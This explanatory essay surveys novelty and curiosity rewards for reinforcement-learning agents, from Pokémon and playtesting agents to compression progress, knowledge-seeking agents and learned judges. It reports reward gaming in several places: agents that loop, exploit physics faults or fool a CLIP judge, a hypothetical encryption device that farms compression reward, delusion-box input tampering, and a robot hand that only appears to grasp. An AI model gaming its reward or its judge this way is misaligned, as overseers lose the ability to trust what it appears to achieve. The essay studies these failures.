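Without the coordinate reward, the agent barely left its starting point, so some reward for exploring was necessary. But a high coordinate count is a poor guide to progress. People finished everything after visiting fewer than half as many coordinates as the agent with all rewards. The agent with ten times the coordinate reward visited well over a thousand more coordinates than people did but rarely got past Brock. These differences are large enough to take seriously, though results for the later milestones varied a lot between runs.

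Episode length also affected the result. Agents in this study started each episode with 10,240 steps and gained 2,048 more for each event, so an agent that completed few events ran out of time early. Whidden's original agent did better with the larger coordinate reward, but it always had 81,920 steps. When Pleines and colleagues gave their own agent the same fixed length, it also reached Cerulean City, but it avoided battles and menus, which are much of the game, to save steps for visiting new coordinates.

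*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) focuses on the opening of the same game and reports a different problem. Its early agents paced between two tiles because every movement earned a small reward. The problem was repetition rather than trivial novelty, and a reward for first visits alone would have given the agents nothing for revisiting the tiles.

Mudireddy and Patibandla kept the rewards for distance moved and for new tiles, and added penalties. An agent lost points when it visited a tile more than three times in an episode, and lost more after five visits. It also lost points for repeating sequences of buttons and for returning to the same small area. Large penalties made training collapse, so they reduced them to between 0.02 and 0.2 points. They also gave a tiny bonus when the last few actions included at least four different ones. An agent could get that bonus by walking round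 a small square, although the penalty for repeated visits would eventually discourage this.

The proportion of episodes with loops fell from 41.2 to 4.7 per cent, based on 1,000 episodes before the change and 1,000 after. An episode counted as having a loop if the agent visited any position more than ten times or triggered the repeated-button detector more than 20 times. The penalties target almost the same behaviour, so the fall mainly shows that the agent learned to avoid them. The final agent left the starting house in about 65 per cent of episodes, but there is no matching figure for the agent without penalties, so it is unclear whether less looping led to more progress.

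A separate comparison tested whether showing the agent a map of the tiles it had visited helped. With the map, the average number of different positions per episode rose from 34.2 to 48.1, and coverage of the first town rose from 12 to 41 per cent. This agrees with *Deep Curiosity Search*, where a similar map helped agents in Montezuma's Revenge. Mudireddy and Patibandla do not say how many agents they trained for each version, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

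They also report that the entropy of the agent's button presses rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits, which is doubtful. By their account, the earlier agent pressed A 32.1 per cent of the time, did nothing 28.4 per cent and moved 27.2 per cent. If those shares describe the same presses, they imply an entropy of at least 1.9 bits for the earlier agent, not 1.21.

### Positions five metres apart

Game companies use novelty-seeking agents to look for faults. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 320 of them at once to explore a game map 500 metres long, 500 metres wide and 50 metres high, with walls to climb, lifts and difficult jumps. A position counted as new only if it was more than five metres from every position already on record. Otherwise the program added a visit to the nearest recorded position.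 The reward at each step was

r = 0.5 × (1 − N/500)

where N is the number of visits to that position so far. All the agents shared one record, which lasted throughout training, so this was a lifelong bonus. At the hundredth visit a position paid 0.4 points, and at the five-hundredth it paid nothing.

The choice of five metres matters because a character's position can vary by tiny amounts. Gordillo and colleagues point out that a small distance produces a long list of positions for the program to store and compare. It could also reward an agent for shuffling about in one place. A platform ten metres square contains about 10,000 separate positions at a distance of ten centimetres but only a handful at five metres, so with the smaller distance an agent could collect new positions for a long time without leaving the platform.

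A large distance makes rewards rare, which makes it harder for the agent to learn. It can also hide real progress. In the Atari game Kangaroo, for example, 16-unit tiles would have hidden a climb. Gordillo and colleagues settled on five metres after a few trials and found that it also worked on other maps, but they do not report results for other distances. Their agents are less than two metres tall, so a game with smaller rooms or a larger character might need a different value.

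After about 24 hours, agents that received a camera view as well as distance measurements had covered about 90 per cent of the map. Agents that moved at random reached only the easily accessible areas. Both groups restarted from rarely visited places, so the difference is probably due to what the trained agents had learned about movement. Gordillo and colleagues repeated each test five times, which makes these results stronger evidence than a description of one run.

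The agents also found faults in the map. They left the map through a section of wall that the researchers had deliberately made passable, and climbed a badly sloped corner instead of taking the lift. Others got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky. The last two faults were unintentional, and the researchers corrected both.

Trips into the sky were useful here because agents made them by exploiting faults in the game, and the purpose was to find such faults. In many games, a designer would treat new positions reached this way as trivial novelty. Gordillo and colleagues still limited these trips by drawing a boundary round the map and ending the episode when an agent crossed it. Without that boundary, an agent that escaped might have kept earning rewards for every five metres of empty space.

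## Arguments for measures that exclude trivial novelty

Gordillo and colleagues used a five-metre spacing and a boundary around the map to exclude two kinds of trivial novelty in one game. Other researchers have looked for a general measure that would work without anyone knowing in advance which kinds of trivial novelty an agent might find.

Three runs on a 20 × 20 torus give examples of trivial novelty. Each lasts 1,000 steps and so contains 1,001 boards. In the first, the agent switches on a random source that sets all 400 cells afresh at every step. In the second, it runs the block counter with ten blocks. In the third, it places a single glider on an empty board and leaves it alone. Under the plain count, the noise and the counter each score the maximum of 1,001, and the glider scores 80. The forum respondents wanted none of these. A better measure should score all three low and give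 more to something intricate, such as the long, unpredictable growth of the acorn.

### Kolmogorov complexity

One idea is to score how much information a run contains. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here l(p) is the length of program p, and U is a fixed computer that runs it. A different computer or programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other.

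Each run takes 1,001 × 400 = 400,400 bits to write out cell by cell. A short program can produce the glider's run from Conway's rules, a starting pattern and the number of steps. Another short program can produce the counter's run from the positions of its blocks and the rule for adding and removing them. The noise almost certainly has no short program. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−20) programs more than 20 bits shorter than n, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. The noise therefore scores about 400,400 bits, far more than the other two.

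Rewarding low complexity is no better, because an empty board would score highest. Rewarding a level of complexity in between is no better either, because an agent could reach it by filling half the board with noise and leaving the rest empty.

Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't capture much of what makes the Game of Life interesting. The rules are deterministic, so a program can reproduce any run from its starting pattern, provided nothing else alters the cells. By this measure, the acorn's 5,206 generations of growth are hardly more complex than a glider's flight.

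### Logical depth and sophistication

Charles Bennett introduced *logical depth* in 1988 to distinguish objects with a long history of computation behind them from objects that are merely random. Depth is the running time of the fastest program that produces the object and is almost as short as the shortest one:

depth(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and l(p) ≤ K(x) + b }

The allowance b is a small number of bits. Noise is shallow because its shortest program does little more than print a stored copy. A glider's board after 5,206 generations is also shallow, because a short program can calculate the glider's position by division without simulating each generation.

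The acorn's board after 5,206 generations is probably deep. Its shortest known description is to start with seven cells and run the rules. A program that listed the debris directly would be quicker but much longer. If no short program produces the board faster, its depth is the time needed for the whole simulation. The measure should apply to the last board and not the whole run, because any program that prints every generation takes a long time.

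Depth is also hard to produce quickly. Bennett proved that no fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a much deeper one, a result called the slow-growth law. But depth is only evidence of a lot of computation, which may have been pointless. Suppose an agent takes a short number, scrambles it a million times with a function that has no shortcut, and draws the result on the board. The board looks like static, but it is deep, because computing it from its short description takes a million scramblings.

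*Sophistication*, which Moshe Koppel proposed at about the same time, separates an object's regularities from its accidental details. One version describes an object x by giving a set S of objects that share its regularities, and then the position of x within S.

soph(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + b }

Sophistication counts only the first part of the description. For the noise, S can be the set of all runs of 400,400 bits, which takes very few bits to describe, so all the information is in the second part and the sophistication is close to zero. The counter, the glider and the acorn also score low because their full descriptions are short, even though the acorn is deep. To score high, an agent would need a board whose regularities need a long description, perhaps one with many different machines that share no common plan.

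Both measures pass the test of the three cases, but no program can compute either exactly. They depend on K, which no program can compute for every object, because some candidate programs run forever and no method reliably identifies them. A file compressor gives only an upper limit on K. It would not detect Conway's rules in the acorn's debris, so it would store the debris almost uncompressed. Decompression would then be fast, and a designer who used its running time to measure depth would wrongly call the board shallow.

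The designer also could not prove that an object has high sophistication. Gregory Chaitin showed that a consistent system of axioms cannot prove that any particular object has a complexity above some fixed limit. Sophistication can exceed complexity by only a small constant, so a similar limit applies to proofs about sophistication.

### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed a measure that a computer can at least approximate. The agent stores everything it observes, and a program keeps looking for shorter ways to encode that history. The reward at each step is the number of bits saved:

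r = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

C is the number of bits needed to encode the history. Both compressors have to encode the same history, including the latest observation, because otherwise new data would hide the improvement. In Schmidhuber's terms, data are beautiful to an observer who can encode them briefly, and interesting only while the encoding is getting shorter. An agent should therefore get bored in the dark, where it soon can't shorten the encoding any further, and in front of white noise, where it can never shorten it at all.

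In *Simple Algorithmic Principles*, an earlier statement of the idea, Schmidhuber (2007) asked for regularities that are unknown but "quickly learnable". In his music example, a listener should choose a song unfamiliar enough to contain something new but familiar enough for them to learn it, rather than one they have just heard ten times or one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality. The right choice therefore depends on the listener, and Schmidhuber rejects earlier theories of beauty that looked for one ideal balance between order and complexity.

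Adding up the rewards shows what the agent would be aiming for over a whole run. If the history starts out empty, the total is

total = cost of each new observation when it arrived − cost of the whole history at the end

The noise takes 400,400 bits to encode on arrival and about 400,400 at the end, so the agent earns nothing for it. Suppose the agent needs 100 steps to learn how the counter works. The boards it sees during those steps take up to 40,000 bits to encode when they arrive and very few afterwards, so the agent earns nearly 40,000 bits and then nothing more. Because the measure rewards the bits saved between first seeing the boards and later understanding them, a slower learner can earn more. An agent that took 200 steps to understand the same pattern could earn almost twice as much.

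On a Life board, the reward also runs out once the compressor has learned Conway's rules. It can then rebuild every run from the starting board and the agent's edits, so an acorn offers no more progress than a blinker. Schmidhuber describes a second measure, the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, under which halving the running time saves one bit. With this measure, an agent could still earn a reward for finding shortcuts. But a method that predicted the board a thousand times faster than simulating it would save only about ten bits, far fewer than learning the rules saves.

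The New Atlantis (2009) doubted that compression explained what people value in art. Reporting on Schmidhuber's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, it asked where the compression was in Jackson Pollock's *Autumn Rhythm*. Even if fractals lie behind the painting, the report argued, people admire the canvas, not the equations. Schmidhuber allows for regularities that a viewer notices only subconsciously, but that makes the claim harder to test. He suggested asking people to rate their enjoyment as they learned to predict a sequence, to see whether they enjoyed it most when their predictions were improving fastest.

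### The encryption objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a different objection with Schmidhuber after that talk. As he recounts in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he agreed that science helps an agent to compress its observations, but argued that the agent could achieve far more compression by building a device that encrypts a regular stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key.

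Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a 256-bit key. The result looks random, so the agent needs a million bits to store it. When the key arrives, the agent can replace the whole stream with a short instruction to encrypt a million ones, plus 256 bits for the key. It earns a reward of almost a million bits. No stream of that length could earn much more, because the total reward cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the data when it arrived. The device can then pick a new key and start again.

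This earns the reward as efficiently as possible, because the data are unlearnable until the last moment and quickly learnable after it. A physicist's observations can seldom be compressed as much or as quickly.

Yudkowsky's account includes no answer from Schmidhuber, but one possible reply is that an ideal compressor would make no progress on the stream, because it would have used the stream's short description from the start. The trick therefore works only on observers with limited computing power. This reply does little to defend the theory, since Schmidhuber intended it for such observers.

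A designer could instead reward improvements in the agent's general rules and ignore facts such as keys. The first demonstration of the device might teach the agent something about encryption, but the hundredth would not be rewarded. This requires distinguishing rules from accidental details. Sophistication is meant to distinguish them, but it is uncomputable, so a practical version would have to approximate it, and the agent might exploit the approximation.

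Another reply accepts the objection but concludes less from it. One forum reader at first took it to refute the idea that compressing what one observes is valuable in itself, then decided that Yudkowsky was making a broader point about how badly people foresee the maximum of a function. Something, such as gold, can be good in ordinary amounts but dreadful when an agent maximises it. On that reading, compression progress may still be worth having, but it should not be a powerful agent's only goal. MIRI presents the exchange similarly, as an example of a designer failing to imagine what a wider search would find.

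The device would be harder to build on a Life board that the agent can see in full. The key would have to be somewhere on the board or in the agent's own edits, so nothing would strictly be hidden. The agent would need a calculation too hard for its compressor to work out, and a small agent on a small board may be unable to make one.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau studied agents whose only aim is to find out which environment they are in. An agent starts with a set of possible environments, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities as it acts. Its prediction, ξ, is the average of the environments' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes two versions, both with a finite lifetime. The *entropy-seeking* agent maximises the expected value of −log ξ, so it seeks observations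 it cannot predict. The *information-seeking* agent maximises the expected change in its beliefs about which environment it is in.

If both agents know that a coin is fair, each toss is worth 1 bit to the entropy-seeking agent and nothing to the information-seeking agent, whose beliefs don't change. If the coin instead has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the first toss is worth 1 bit to both agents and later tosses are worth nothing. In general, the information gain is the entropy of the overall prediction minus the average entropy that remains once the agent knows the environment. The second term is zero in deterministic environments, so the two agents coincide there, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes.

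Noise therefore distracts the entropy-seeking agent in the same way as a noisy TV. The agent can also miss knowledge if the probabilities of the next observation are allowed to add up to less than one, as they can when a program stops producing output. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* gives an example in which only one action can tell two environments apart, and the agent may fail to choose it.

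In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Orseau asked whether agents would tamper with their own inputs if they had a "delusion box", which sits between the agent and the world and rewrites observations using any program the agent chooses. A reward-seeking agent would set the box to always show the highest reward. An agent that wanted its predictions to come true would set it to show something constant. A knowledge-seeking agent has no use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that, of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected.

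The argument is sound for made-up observations, but it does not cover trivial ones. The contents of a sealed book of a million random binary digits are a fact about the world, and an agent gains one bit from each digit it reads, which counts as much as a bit of information about physics. An entropy-seeking agent might also connect its inputs to a source of real randomness, which the box in the argument does not supply.

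The result also assumes an ideal agent that judges its whole history by fixed starting beliefs, so learning a fact a second time earns it nothing. A real program might measure knowledge by how much a neural network changes. An agent able to reset that network could then collect the reward again by relearning what it had lost. Davis's restart bug similarly renewed the bonus on familiar boards.

### Variety as the goal of behaviour

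The measures so far reward an agent for learning, so it has little to do once it understands its world. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), argue for a goal that lasts after the agent has finished learning. Under their *maximum occupancy principle*, an agent tries to keep the widest possible range of future actions and states open, and to use that range. Food, energy and other rewards matter only because they let the agent keep moving.

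This is the most developed case for treating variety as an end in itself. Designers usually have to pick a reward function somewhat arbitrarily. A cleaning robot, for example, could maximise the weight of dust it collects, or the volume, or its energy efficiency. Animals also vary their behaviour in familiar places, where a pure reward-maximiser would settle on the best routine. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues take that variety as the starting point. They prove that, if rare paths count for more, the measure changes smoothly, and the occupancy of a path is the sum of the occupancies of its steps, then entropy is the only possible measure. The value of a state is

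V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ (α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)) ]

H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the next state. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and only their ratio affects the best policy. In a deterministic world, the current state and action determine the next state, so the second term is zero and only the variety of actions counts.

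Survival follows from this formula without a separate reward for it. A dead agent has one option for ever, so death has a value of zero. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp( (β H(S′ | s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)) / α )

Suppose an agent has nine actions, one of which kills it while the other eight return it to the same position. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, the value of staying alive is about 20.8, and the agent picks the fatal action only about once in a billion choices, giving up a little variety now to keep much more later. With γ = 0, it ignores the future and picks the fatal action one time in nine.

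Simulated agents of this kind behaved in ways that look purposeful. One lived in four connected rooms with a food source in each and lost a unit of energy at every step. It visited every location unless the food was too meagre, and headed straight for food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food mostly stayed near one source, and an agent that moved at random starved. In another simulation, a mouse lured a cat round an obstacle to reach the food behind it, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. An agent rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise in 90 per cent of its circuits. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin without any task reward.

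Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had the comparison agents take some random actions, adjusted so that they survived about as long as the agents following the principle. This avoided comparing a careful agent with a reckless one. But we should still expect more variety from the agents following the principle, because it favors variety and the other rewards don't. The simulations show that an agent can be both varied and competent, but they don't show that its variety is useful to anyone else.

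The formula also rewards its own kind of trivial novelty. In a room with 100 buttons that do nothing, an agent can get an action entropy of ln 100, or about 4.6, at every step, compared with ln 9, or about 2.2, on open floor with nine possible moves. An agent with α = 1 and β = 0 would do best to stand by the buttons and press them at random. A designer could merge actions that have the same effect, but would then have to decide which effects count as the same, as with state abstraction.

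Noise can attract these agents too. In a version of the four rooms where one room moved the agent at random, agents with a larger β spent more time in that room. Farsighted agents spent less time there because they could not reliably get food from inside it.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues observe that in open space with few constraints, their principle amounts to a random walk. The Life board is close to a worst case for this principle, because an agent free to edit any cell faces few constraints and so would edit at random. It would not protect the life on the board, because an empty board allows as many edits as a full one. A designer might change that by allowing edits only next to living cells. The agent would then have a reason to keep something alive, because an empty board would leave it nothing to do.

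### The three cases compared

The table shows how each formula scores the three runs, assuming that the agent keeps to a fixed plan in the last two and that the score for the hand-written list is a product over at least ten shapes, including a glider gun.

| Measure | Noise | Block counter | Glider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-state count | 1,001 | 1,001 | 80 |
| Kolmogorov complexity | About 400,400 bits | Low | Low |
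| Logical depth | Low | Low | Low |
| Sophistication | Low | Low | Low |
| Compression progress | None | Only while learning | Only while learning |
| Entropy-seeking | About 400 bits per step, for ever | Only while learning | Only while learning |
| Information-seeking | None once the agent knows the source is random | Only while learning | Only while learning |
| Maximum occupancy | High if β is above zero | None | None |
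| Hand-written list | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Several measures give low scores to all three runs, at least once the agent has finished learning. A constant score of zero would do the same, so a useful measure must also score interesting runs higher, which is harder. Of the measures here, only logical depth clearly ranks the acorn's debris above the glider for a reason that still holds after learning, and it cannot be computed.

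### People and models as judges

If no formula separates good variety from bad, a designer can use ratings from people, or from a model trained on what people have written and drawn. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) recommended learning human values in detail, as a basis for further reflection, instead of using a simple design.

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to curiosity in *OMNI*. Learning progress alone is a poor guide for an agent that can choose among a huge number of tasks, because the agent may make endless progress on dull variations of the same one. They told a language model which tasks the agent could already do and asked it which of the others would be interesting to learn next. In a simpler game similar to Minecraft, agents trained this way learned more of the worthwhile tasks than agents that chose tasks by learning progress alone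 or at random. In a later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the language model also wrote the code for new environments.

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach to artificial life in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*. They used CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, to turn each frame of a simulation into a list of numbers. One of their searches looked for simulations that kept producing frames whose numbers were far from those of all earlier frames. They report finding cellular automata as open-ended as the Game of Life. This search still rewards new things, much as a count does, but what qualifies as new depends on the network. Noise should score low, because CLIP probably gives similar numbers to two frames of static, which also look alike to people. The block counter should score low too, since one scatter of dots looks like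 another.

Such a judge is reliable mainly for the kinds of picture it has learned from, and a search can produce other kinds. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) evolved images to satisfy an image classifier. The classifier identified some of them with over 99 per cent confidence although people could see nothing recognizable in them, and it mistook one patch of static for a lion. Goh and colleagues found in 2021 that CLIP could mistake an apple for an iPod if someone stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on the fruit. An agent that can place blocks on a Life board might mislead CLIP in the same way, by writing words there.

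Human judges make mistakes too. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment on learning from human feedback, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the problem grows by training language models to score well with an imperfect copy of a judge. The original judge's scores rose at first, but with enough optimisation they fell while the copy's scores kept rising.

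A learned judge is therefore most useful when the search optimises only weakly for its ratings or when something else checks the result. OMNI's language model chose what an agent practised, and the game determined whether the agent had succeeded. An agent rewarded directly for a high rating would also be rewarded for exploiting the judge's errors.

### Lists and the complexity of value

The forum respondent who proposed a list of valued structures relied on a broader argument, that no short formula captures what people value. Arbital's *Complexity of value* starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people want for their own sake, which includes novelty, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. The entry claims that nobody could encode this list in one page of computer code, partly because many of the terms seem to have no simple definition that separates valuable cases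 from worthless ones. To encode "beauty", for example, a program would need a rule for identifying beautiful things.

A version of the LessWrong entry *Complexity of value* adds that the listed values do not seem to reduce to one another, even though people often pursue several at once. Somebody who values both friendship and knowledge would not give up all friendship for a little more knowledge. On this account, an agent that maximised novelty would capture one of these values and miss the rest. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* suggests that a wrong goal might result only in "a dull, boring loss".

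Arbital acknowledges that the claim cannot be settled without a theory of what makes something valuable. If such a theory showed that all value came from one simple source, a short formula might exist. The short rules of Conway's Game of Life produce intricate results, but producing intricate results is a different task from identifying valuable ones. The same rules generate gliders and many boards of dull debris. A reward has to tell the two apart, and the complexity-of-value argument is about how much information that takes.

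The same argument also counts against the list it was meant to support. A Gosper gun fits in a rectangle of 36 by 9 cells, or 324 bits, and most of the other shapes are smaller, so ten of them would easily fit on one page of code. If no page of code can contain what people value, a page of favourite patterns can't either, although it may come closer for a Life board than for the world.

An agent could also easily get the best score on the list with a dull board. Davis's test board held a glider gun with an eater that destroyed every glider, and this machine disturbs nothing around it. On a large board, an agent could set out rows of these machines with still lifes and oscillators between them, although the respondent doubted that anyone could build a dense grid of the listed shapes. The gliders in flight count as well, so every type would be present for the whole run. If the oscillators have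 periods that divide the gun's 30, such as 2 and 3, the entire board repeats every 30 generations. The list therefore fails to exclude repetition, just as the count fails to exclude endless static. A designer who multiplied the two scores would get the same repeating board with a block counter in one corner to raise the count.

### Objections to a goal and objections to a means

The complexity-of-value argument matters only if novelty is the goal, because a bonus that only helps an agent with a task does not need to capture anything people value. The encryption objection is also mainly about goals. A bonus for compression progress would do harm only if it diverted the agent into building an encryption device, and a designer watching the task score would notice.

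A forum discussion of Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* drew the same distinction between seeking novelty as a means and valuing it for itself. One commenter held that efficient optimisers do exhibit boredom while they explore unfamiliar territory. Another compared this to saying that they feel hunger whenever they need to eat to live. An agent that explores only to find the best option will stop exploring once it finds it, then repeat that option for ever. Novelty's usefulness in that search is a good reason to use it as a means, but a poor reason to think that such an agent would share the human dislike of monotony.

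Noise and trivial actions are a problem whether exploration is a means to another goal or an end in itself, because an agent that stands at a noisy screen or presses buttons that do nothing is not exploring. When exploration is a means, the harm varies in degree, and a cap on the reward, a fading bonus or a better state abstraction may be enough to contain it. Depth and sophistication are uncomputable, which is also a problem in both cases because a program cannot give a reward that it cannot calculate.

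The count fails as a sole goal wherever the agent's edits allow a block counter and the agent is capable enough to find it. Changing the measure prevents that trick, but each computable replacement can be maximized by something else trivial, such as a revealed key, a book of random digits, a bank of dead buttons or a picture that fools the judge. How much this matters depends on what the designer stands to lose. Someone who wants an agent to make interesting patterns on a Life board can try another reward if they dislike the result.
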